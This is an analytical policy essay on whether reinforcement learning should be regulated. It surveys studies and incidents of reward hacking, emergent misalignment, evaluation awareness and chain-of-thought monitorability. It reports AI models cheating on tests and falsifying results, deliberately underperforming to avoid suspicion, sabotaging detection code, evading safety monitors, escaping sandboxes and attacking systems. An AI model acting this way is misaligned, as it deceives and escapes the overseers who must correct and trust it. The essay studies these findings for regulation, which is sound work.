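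| Model | Cheating rate, standard tasks | Cheating rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The two DeepSeek models are the most useful pair to compare because they share the same pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly by supervised fine-tuning, and trained R1-Zero by RL without any example answers. R1-Zero cheated far more than V3 in all four families of tasks. However, R1-Zero also lacked the later training that DeepSeek used to make its public reasoning model helpful and harmless, and this may explain part of the gap. Thaman accepts that the comparison does not isolate RL, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, treats the comparison as suggestive.

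Thaman's smallest percentages also look too precise for the number of tests. Each model attempted ten instances of a six-step task in each family. One exploit in those 60 steps would be a rate of 1.7%, yet the listed rates for V3 range from 0.4% to 0.8%. The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is so wide that this doesn't change the main result, but the decimals deserve little weight.

Claude Opus 4.5, in the bottom row of the table, never cheated on the standard tasks. Its developer also used RL, as one part of a longer process that included training for safety and helpfulness. A rule covering all models trained with RL would therefore cover both the worst and the best model in Thaman's test, which matters as much to a legislator as the DeepSeek results.

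Low rates on one benchmark may not last, though. Rogero, citing METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6, the next version, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one difficult set of tasks. In June 2026, Cursor used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. That model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Whether this was cheating depends on what the instructions allowed, but either way the benchmark score overstated the model's skill. Later that month METR recorded a higher cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same software.

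### Watching the habit form

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is a better test of cause and effect than comparing different models. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add too many disclaimers, because they scored well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the habits appeared, changed the environments and resumed training.

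Only the later checkpoint had these habits, after three more days of RL. Anthropic said the notes to the reviewer came from particular environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer, and that the model carried the behaviour over to tasks where it made no sense.

Other developments during training are harder to see. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples from system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was taking the grader into account in about 5% of sampled RL attempts, including some where neither the prompt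 nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

In Claude Fable 5, the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to cheat, and the difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed the activity that represented the grader, the model earned less reward. This is fairly direct evidence that the model used information about the grader to score well, although doing so isn't always cheating, just as a student can ask what an exam covers without cheating.

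### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that writes code that works only on the tests it is given is a nuisance. A legislature would have much more reason to act if learning to cheat also made models deceptive or destructive in unrelated situations.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the main experiment on this question in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users want, and it is "emergent" here because nobody trained the model to show it. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompts or by training it further on artificial documents that described them. They then ran RL on coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its products and knew to be open to cheating.

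The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals of its own, and pretended to share its developers' aims while privately reasoning otherwise. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

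Ordinary safety training only partly fixed this. After the researchers applied RL from human feedback using typical chatbot questions, the model behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned in longer tasks with tools. A regulator who tested it only by chatting with it would have missed the misalignment.

Three remedies did work. One was to stop the model from cheating, and another was to make the safety training more varied, so that it covered more than conversation. The most surprising was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. A common explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to break rules in general, but if the prompt permits cheating, the model learns only to do what the prompt allows. Rogero cautions that researchers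 don't understand well why the method works, and that others have found gaps in it.

All three remedies leave RL in place. Inoculation prompting keeps even the flawed rewards, but a short change to the instructions greatly affects what the model learns from them. A regulator who knew only that a developer had used RL, and how much, could not tell whether the developer had made that change.

The result has been only partly reproduced. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, using openly available models and programming-contest problems (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, reliably learned to cheat, but wider misalignment appeared less consistently. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models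 trained with RL alone cheated but did not show the more extreme behaviour.

The replications show that learning to cheat does not always make a model act against its developers. They can't show which difference from Anthropic's experiment mattered, because they used both different models and different tasks. The artificial documents may partly explain the different results. A document that describes a trick as cheating may teach a model what sort of AI system uses the trick, as well as how it works. A model that finds the same trick by trial and error might not associate it with that sort of system.

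In a larger experiment in 2026, Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 real RL environments that other models had cheated in, or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. The researchers then put the model into simulated versions of security incidents from that summer. It broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems to complete its task. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to evade safety monitoring. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree.

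Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents found that, in one simplified simulation, the model trained to cheat carried out a whole attack in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%). Eight of Anthropic's production models never did so, although they had also been through RL. This is the clearest sign so far that the training environments matter more than the technique. But the comparison is extreme, because no developer would deliberately train a product only on environments known to be faulty. The experiment can't show how much harm would come from a mix in which 5% or 10% were faulty.

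The misconduct in this experiment also differs from what MacDiarmid and colleagues saw. The 2025 model sometimes reasoned about malicious goals of its own, whereas the 2026 model mostly seems to have pursued a high score regardless of the damage. A reckless model may do just as much harm in a particular case, but its behaviour is easier to predict because it follows from the task and the way the model expects to be scored.

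### Does more reinforcement learning make it worse?

A cap on RL makes most sense if misbehaviour increases with the amount of RL. Højmark and colleagues, of the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, provide the best evidence that something does increase. They studied checkpoints from an RL run that was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model would do what its grader rewarded or what its developers preferred when the two conflicted. Asking it directly would not work well, because a capable model may recognise the question as a test, so they trained two copies of a checkpoint, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded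 honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

To compare gaps like these, the researchers often use log-odds, which avoid squeezing differences together near 0% and 100%:

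Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often the model shows a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it, and p₂ is how often it does so when their preferences are reversed. For the broken promises, Δ is about 0.7 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. Switching the preferences so that the grader favoured a broken promise therefore roughly doubled the odds of one early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 later on.

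The same trend appeared with harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between the grader's preference and those of users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more, averaged over 14 coding tests. When the conflict was between two of those other parties, the gap stayed flat or changed much less. This comparison is a useful control because all the gaps should have grown if later checkpoints had simply become better at acting on whatever they had read.

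Still, this evidence comes from a single training run, the trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the promise experiment compares only two checkpoints. That experiment also measures how closely a model follows its grader, not how much harm it does. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time and the early one 76%. More RL made the model follow the described grader more closely, so the effect on its behaviour depended on what that grader rewarded.

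That is only partly reassuring. A model that is honest because it expects a reward for honesty may stop being honest when nobody is scoring it or when the grader is easy to fool. It could also do well on safety tests just because it expects a reward for doing so.

Højmark and colleagues used the same method on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's behaviour towards that preference by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained specifically to cheat. Training on cheating therefore had a large effect here, though the effect of RL in general may be different.

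By contrast, Anthropic found no clear rise during RL in a different kind of misbehaviour. After the summer's incidents, the company looked for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a rule and then argues its way around it. In the most common form, the model decided that it could ignore a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. Anthropic used another model to flag such cases in the RL runs of five Claude models. The share of attempts flagged fell from 4.1% early in training to 2.1% late on for Mythos Preview, and from 3.4% to 2.0% for Mythos 5. It stayed roughly flat, between about 2.4% and 2.9%, for the other three.

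The company also tested checkpoints of Claude Opus 5 in simulated situations designed to bring out severe biased reasoning, scoring each run from 1 (best) to 10. The average score improved as RL progressed, from about 4.4 early on to 1.7 near the end. Adding environments meant to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning further.

These findings are compatible, since biased reasoning is not the same as siding with a grader, and the o3 run had no safety training while Anthropic's runs did. But they rule out a simple relationship in which each extra unit of RL adds a fixed amount of misconduct. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. According to Rogero, the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more, and on one benchmark they cheat less. Developers also seldom publish how much RL each model received, so readers can't tell the amounts from Thaman's table.

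A proper test would involve training copies of one base model with RL for different lengths of time and with different proportions of faulty environments, then measuring how they behave in other settings. None of these studies did that. Until one does, any numerical cap on RL would have to be justified by RL's effect on capability, because the evidence on misbehaviour gives no basis for a particular number.

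### Supervised fine-tuning can do the same damage

Models can also learn bad habits without RL. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes, which the models learned to imitate. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also behaved badly in response to ordinary questions about other subjects. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans, or gave people malicious advice. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

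Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second result resembles inoculation prompting because the model produces the same bad code in a context that makes it acceptable, and the bad behaviour does not spread. In both cases, what a model learns depends partly on the apparent reason for its behaviour during training.

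In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to imitate examples of cheating on small, low-stakes tasks. The models went on to cheat in new situations, and in some cases they also showed unrelated harmful behaviour, as Thaman notes in his review of earlier work. So even if a legislature banned RL, a developer could still produce a cheating model by training it on examples of cheating.

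Rogero gives an older example from medicine that didn't involve RL. Researchers trained a model on labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. The model learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Any training that relies on an imperfect measure of success can go wrong like this.

A harmless case at OpenAI shows how a habit learned through RL can pass to later models through fine-tuning. The company trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. RL made such answers more common. OpenAI then used some of them as examples for fine-tuning later models, which also mentioned goblins excessively. A regulator who examined only the later models' RL would have missed the source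 of the habit.

RL still carries an extra risk because it can strengthen cheating that nobody had thought of. With fine-tuning, a developer can search the examples for bad ones before training. The insecure-code experiments show that RL isn't necessary for broad misalignment, but they don't show that RL and fine-tuning are equally likely to cause it by accident.

### Faulty environments and the 2026 incidents

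In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies named their RL environments as one source of the problem and paused some training. OpenAI paused for two weeks and Anthropic for several. Redwood Research, an outside group that examined the OpenAI case, concluded that the agents were seeking high scores rather than following a longer-term scheme.

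Anthropic's account of its own environments is the most detailed. By spring 2026, its staff were producing new environments faster than its checks could handle. In April, the company stopped all changes to the environments for about a month to rebuild the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after repairs. Some allowed cheating, while others were broken or wrongly configured. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

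The company concluded that environments where a model can cheat, or has to cheat to succeed, are "disproportionately large contributors" to misaligned behaviour. Impossible tasks are dangerous because the model can learn only to cheat from them.

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). He did not call them the only cause. When Anthropic examined three of its incidents in detail, it found no single origin for the biased reasoning that worried it most. The tests were also badly set up, because the models were told they had no internet access when they did.

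OpenAI's case suggests that faulty environments can be hard to recognise even during training. Rogero reports that the company's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain control of it. OpenAI discovered this only after a system crash. It fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but the models found another way in within days. An environment whose design looks sound can still reward cheating if a model can reach something outside it.

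Companies have an interest in blaming their training environments, because they can then treat the problem as one of quality control, handle it themselves and keep their main method of improving models. The experiment with the 80 environments partly addresses this concern, since Anthropic compared the same model before and after the training. An independent replication would be more convincing. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents under an agreement that gives it access to staff and records.

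Some later models have also behaved better while RL continued. In a simulated security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. On tasks that tempted the models to break out of a restricted environment, the figures were 59% and 0%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better training environments and more training in good behaviour, but other things also changed between the two models, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

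Thaman also found that repairs help. When he tightened the checks and hid files that the models had no reason to see, the cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This shows that developers can remove opportunities to cheat without making tasks harder to do honestly. But because he made the changes after the models had finished training, the result doesn't show whether the models had become less inclined to cheat.

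Lowering a model's reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating may backfire. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and prefers to fix the scoring so that the trick no longer works. If legislators see fewer detected cases, models could be cheating less or hiding it better.

### The best target for a rule

This example uses invented numbers to show how the amount of RL and the quality of its environments together affect how many shortcuts training reinforces. Suppose a developer runs five million attempts, about as many as DeepSeek used for its first reasoning model. If 10% take place in faulty environments, and the model finds a rewarded shortcut in 1% of those attempts, training will reinforce 5,000 shortcuts. Repairing nine-tenths of the faulty environments would reduce this to 500. Cutting RL by nine-tenths would too, but it would also remove nine-tenths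 of the sound training. Doubling the RL while halving the proportion of faulty environments would leave the number at 5,000.

In practice, the rate of cheating wouldn't stay at 1%, because every rewarded shortcut makes the next one more likely. So the amount of RL matters, but mostly because more RL strengthens whatever behaviour the environments reward.

Of the possible targets for regulation, the evidence best supports the quality of the rewards, including the environments and instructions that go with them. RL itself is a poor target because some models trained with it almost never cheat, while others do so constantly. Regulators might reasonably use the amount of RL to decide which developers' environments to examine, since more attempts mean more chances for a fault to do damage. A limit on the amount of RL would be hard to justify on this evidence.

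Reward quality is much harder to write into law than a limit on the number of training operations. Anthropic's reviewers had full access and every reason to be careful, yet they approved environments that their monitors had correctly flagged. It also isn't clear how many faults are too many. The experiment with 80 faulty environments shows what happens when nearly everything is wrong, and the production models show that some faults are tolerable. Nobody has published results for the range in between, where a legal standard would have to fall.

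## Does reinforcement learning teach models to recognise tests?

Many legal duties rely on tests, including the evaluations in the EU AI Act and the independent testing that California's experts want. These tests are meant to show roughly how a model behaves in real use, so they don't work if the model recognises them and changes its behaviour as a result.

If tests become less reliable, the case for rules based on inputs becomes stronger by comparison, because a developer's training records don't depend on how the model behaves when it is being tested. This supports compute thresholds as much as rules on training methods. It supports a rule on RL in particular only if RL is what makes models recognise tests.

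Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. It is part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. An early sign came in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus guessed during an information-retrieval test that someone had planted part of its prompt "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

### Asking models directly

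The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to show it a transcript of an AI system at work and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and telling the two apart perfectly gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents working with tools.

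Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its output would go to a user or to a grader. If four of the five answers suggested a test, the transcript scored 0.8. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

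Small differences between the models' scores mean little, though. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models. The scores also depended on which AI system had written the transcript. All the models rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than transcripts from GPT or Gemini models, whatever the task.

A more basic doubt is whether the models recognise tests or just the way people usually write them. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. On these prompts, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.491, down from 0.644. Both had apparently been judging by format. The best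 open model still scored 0.622, so some recognition remained.

Direct questions also show only what a model can work out when someone raises the subject. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what the model would notice without being asked. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

### Unprompted remarks

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which in some models includes remarks that the situation looks like a test. Apollo Research found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs on some tests for scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that a model's developers would reject.

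The most direct evidence about RL comes from a 2025 study of anti-scheming training by Apollo Research and OpenAI. A follow-up by two of the researchers, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), examines the evidence in more depth. The checkpoints studied were from o3's RL for capability, which included no alignment tasks and came before any safety training. During this RL, the share of alignment-test runs in which o3 remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share of runs with such remarks stayed at zero.

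The researchers also tracked a broader behaviour they call metagaming, in which the model reasons about how someone will score or monitor it, beyond anything in the scenario itself. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length hardly changed. OpenAI has seen the same trend in more recent RL runs.

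One comparison suggests that o3 came to pay more attention to the consequences of its score over training. In a question-and-answer test, the researchers told o3 that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain level would stop OpenAI from deploying it. Its remarks about the evaluation increased over training. When the researchers instead told it that a score below that level would block deployment, the remarks did not increase. They told o3 about the evaluation in both versions, so a better ability to spot tests can't explain the difference.

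A related post, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, reports that during the same kind of training the model came to favour hints about what would be rewarded over direct instructions. This fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that later o3 checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely.

The increase in remarks did not come with a lasting change in conduct, however. In a test where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during RL but ended close to where it began.

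### Other stages have the same effect

Remarks about testing by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over training, according to Li and colleagues, who cite its system card. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the head of Apollo Research said he understood that this came mostly from alignment fine-tuning, whereas o3's awareness looked more like a result of RL for capability. If he is right, a limit on capability RL would have done little to reduce Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests.

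The developer of the OLMo models has released checkpoints from every stage of training, so researchers can track when models start to mention being tested. OLMo 3.1 has the same base model, fine-tuning data and RL data as OLMo 3, but had about three more weeks of RL. Researchers at the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that OLMo 3.1 mentioned being tested roughly twice as often as OLMo 3. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, then gave 444 harmful requests, eight times each, to checkpoints from the whole of training. The base model mentioned testing in about 1% of its reasoning. The rate rose sharply after supervised fine-tuning, then fell steeply after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It rose again by about half during RL.

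They found that the fine-tuning examples probably caused the first jump. The examples came from DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of its answers to a large set of safety prompts contained such remarks, compared with only 8% of the preferred answers in the DPO data, which came from a different model. OLMo may have learned to imitate the remarks in its fine-tuning examples. DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with RL, so the behaviour could have started in one company's RL and reached another organisation's model through distillation, but nobody has traced it back that far.

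*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured the same stages with 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. A judge model looked for even weak signs that OLMo thought it was being tested.

| Training stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model, after RL | 3.2% | 6.1% |

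The larger model's rate rose clearly in the last stage, but the smaller model's change could be due to chance. DPO made little difference here, whereas Bharadwaj and Kirk saw a collapse, perhaps because harmful requests and honesty questions prompt different remarks. In both studies, supervised fine-tuning produced a large increase before any RL.

### Awareness that models don't mention

Heidari and colleagues also used a linear probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six open models, yet at least 93.9% of every model's answers contained no remark about testing. The probe's score for a prompt was also almost no help in predicting whether the model would make such a remark. A low rate of remarks is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't noticed it is being tested.

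The probe could already distinguish the two kinds of prompt in OLMo's base model. It worked better after supervised fine-tuning, and its performance changed very little after that. So RL may have had more effect on how often the larger OLMo model mentioned testing than on its ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

Between the end of o3's capability RL and its release, reasoning about scoring or monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test where the model could falsify a log, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The later safety training appears to have helped, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had adopted better reasons or had stopped writing the old ones down. Over the same period, the same kind of reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the question-and-answer test, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

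How much people can learn from a model's chain of thought is changing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, and examined how this varies with pretraining, RL and thinking time. OpenAI separately studied how well models can control what their reasoning contains. Larger models had more control, but models had less after additional post-training. This is the opposite of what one would expect if RL were steadily making reasoning less informative.

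OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over its chain of thought. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor because it is more capable, and denies training directly on the content of its reasoning. OpenAI is judging its own training, and the two models differ in too many ways for outsiders to isolate the effect of RL.

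### Is it just general capability?

A model that is better at everything should also be better at spotting a test, whatever training produced the improvement. In support of this view, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used probes on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that awareness of being tested rose with model size along a power law (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*).

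The pattern looks much weaker within a single family. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. For Qwen, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.711 in the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, then dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered. For Gemma, it fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as the models got bigger.

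Post-training seems to matter more than size. In a study of 37 open models, Nayan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07 to AUROC, while training a base model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. Turning on a model's "thinking" mode made no reliable difference, but that result has little bearing on RL because the mode is turned on or off after RL has finished.

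Size is only a proxy for capability, and capability could still explain the results of the o3 and OLMo comparisons because RL was also improving the models' abilities. The best evidence against that explanation comes from the two versions of o3's question-and-answer test, since the model was equally capable in both.

### Text about AI tests

Pretraining data contains research papers, news stories and forum posts about AI evaluations, so a model could learn what evaluations look like from reading about them. This is plausible because OLMo's internal activity differed between tests and real use before any post-training. Manek found no sign that his models had memorised the benchmark, but his checks can't rule out a general familiarity with writing about AI testing.

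However, pretraining text can't explain a change that occurs after pretraining. OLMo 3 and 3.1 share the same pretraining text, as do all the o3 checkpoints. Pretraining may supply knowledge about tests, and later training may determine how often models use it. If so, newer base models will have more of this knowledge than older ones, because people have written so much about evaluation awareness since 2024.

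### Environments that look like tests

RL environments and tests both give the model an artificial task with a clear end and a hidden scoring method. A model that has made millions of attempts at such tasks might start to treat anything similar as another scored exercise. The odd notes that Claude Mythos Preview wrote to "the reviewer" came from environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer.

On this account, RL is still involved, but the problem arises because the training tasks are artificial. This fits o3's behaviour, since the model could have learned to look for a grader on coding tasks and then done the same on alignment tests. If this is right, more realistic training environments could reduce the problem without any cut in RL.

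Some evidence from the testing side supports this. Bharadwaj and Kirk got the fewest remarks on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic and detailed prompts. However, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was, so "realism" may be the wrong word for what matters. A simulated office with convincing emails won't help much if nobody would ask an assistant to do the task.

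### An experiment that would settle it

To separate these explanations, a developer would need several copies of one base model, some given no RL, some a little and some a lot. Half of the RL-trained copies would practise on obviously artificial tasks and half on tasks that closely resemble real work, with the same scoring. The developer would repeat this with a second base model, pretrained without text about AI evaluations, and then compare copies that had reached the same level of ability.

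| If the main cause is | The experiment should show |
|---|---|
| General capability | Equally able copies are equally aware, however they were trained |
| Text about AI tests | The second base model stays much less aware, even after a lot of RL |
| Test-like environments | Awareness rises with RL on artificial tasks but hardly at all on realistic ones |
| RL as such | Awareness rises with the amount of RL on both kinds of task |

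No published study appears to have done all this. The comparison of OLMo 3 with OLMo 3.1 comes closest because it holds the base model and the data constant and varies the amount of RL. But it doesn't vary the realism of the tasks, and it measures only the models' remarks. It also compares two points in a single training process, and the models are much smaller than those that current laws cover.

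The evidence so far supports the claim that more RL can make a model mention testing more often. Results from base models and supervised fine-tuning count against the stronger claim that RL is the main reason models can recognise tests.

### How badly could this mislead a regulator?

The effect on a test result depends on how often the model recognises the test and on how much its behaviour then changes:

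measured rate = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

Here a is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, h₁ is how often it does something harmful in those runs, and h₂ is how often it does so in the others. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 60% of test runs and does nothing harmful in those runs. Its harm rate in testing will be 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10%, or 4%, so a law that blocked models above 5% would allow it.

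Measured effects on open models are much smaller. In the Goodfire and AI Security Institute study, models remarked on testing in 3–6% of attempts and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those attempts. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point. The true effect of the remarks may be even smaller, because the requests that look most like tests are often ones a model would refuse anyway. However, the calculation leaves out any tests that the model recognised without saying so.

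Frontier models give more cause for concern. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed remarks about testing from a model's reasoning, its covert behaviour increased, which is evidence that awareness of being tested had been improving its results. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model remarks on testing significantly more often than earlier models did, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on an Anthropic model's alignment because the model mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable. A law that required an independent evaluation would have to specify what happens when the evaluator refuses to give a verdict.

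The error can also go the other way. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* raises the possibility that a model may comply with a harmful request because it thinks nothing is real and sees no harm in complying. Nayan and colleagues tested 35 open models on harmful requests framed in several ways. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader and slightly fewer, 12.2%, when it described the situation as real. But calling the situation hypothetical raised some models' compliance by as much as 30 percentage points. Because the effect varies between models, a regulator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

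Tests of what a model *can* do are probably more reliable than tests of what it *tends* to do. A model can't pass a test of finding software vulnerabilities just by recognising the test, because it still has to find one. The main risk is that a model deliberately underperforms, as o3 did in about a tenth of runs in a test designed to encourage this. A rule triggered by dangerous capabilities would therefore be more reliable than one that let a developer release a model because it had behaved well in tests.

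That gives input rules an advantage over behavioural tests, but it doesn't make inputs better predictors of harm. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations misses the same models whether or not they recognise tests. Limiting RL wouldn't make the tests trustworthy again, since a model can also learn to recognise them from examples written by another model.

A less demanding step is to make test results easier to interpret. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish a measure of evaluation awareness next to each safety result, so that readers can discount scores from tests that models easily recognise. OpenAI researchers have proposed building tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. When Li and colleagues tried this, traces of the original model's style still affected how test-like the conversation looked, even after they replaced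 the last nine messages.

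## Should long-horizon reinforcement learning agents be forbidden?

If an AI system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, passing is weak evidence that it will behave well afterwards. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) conclude that governments should forbid developers to build some AI systems. The article was published in *Science*, and its five authors include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their proposal is the strictest prominent example of a rule on how AI models are trained.

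The ban would cover long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability. The article defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, the lead author, Michael Cohen, called long-horizon RL agents the central example in current research. The definition would also include systems that search through possible plans without RL, but it would exclude much of today's RL. In the weekday task, for example, an attempt is over in minutes and the only reward is for passing five tests, so training doesn't encourage planning beyond the end of the attempt.

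### Why an agent might take control of its reward

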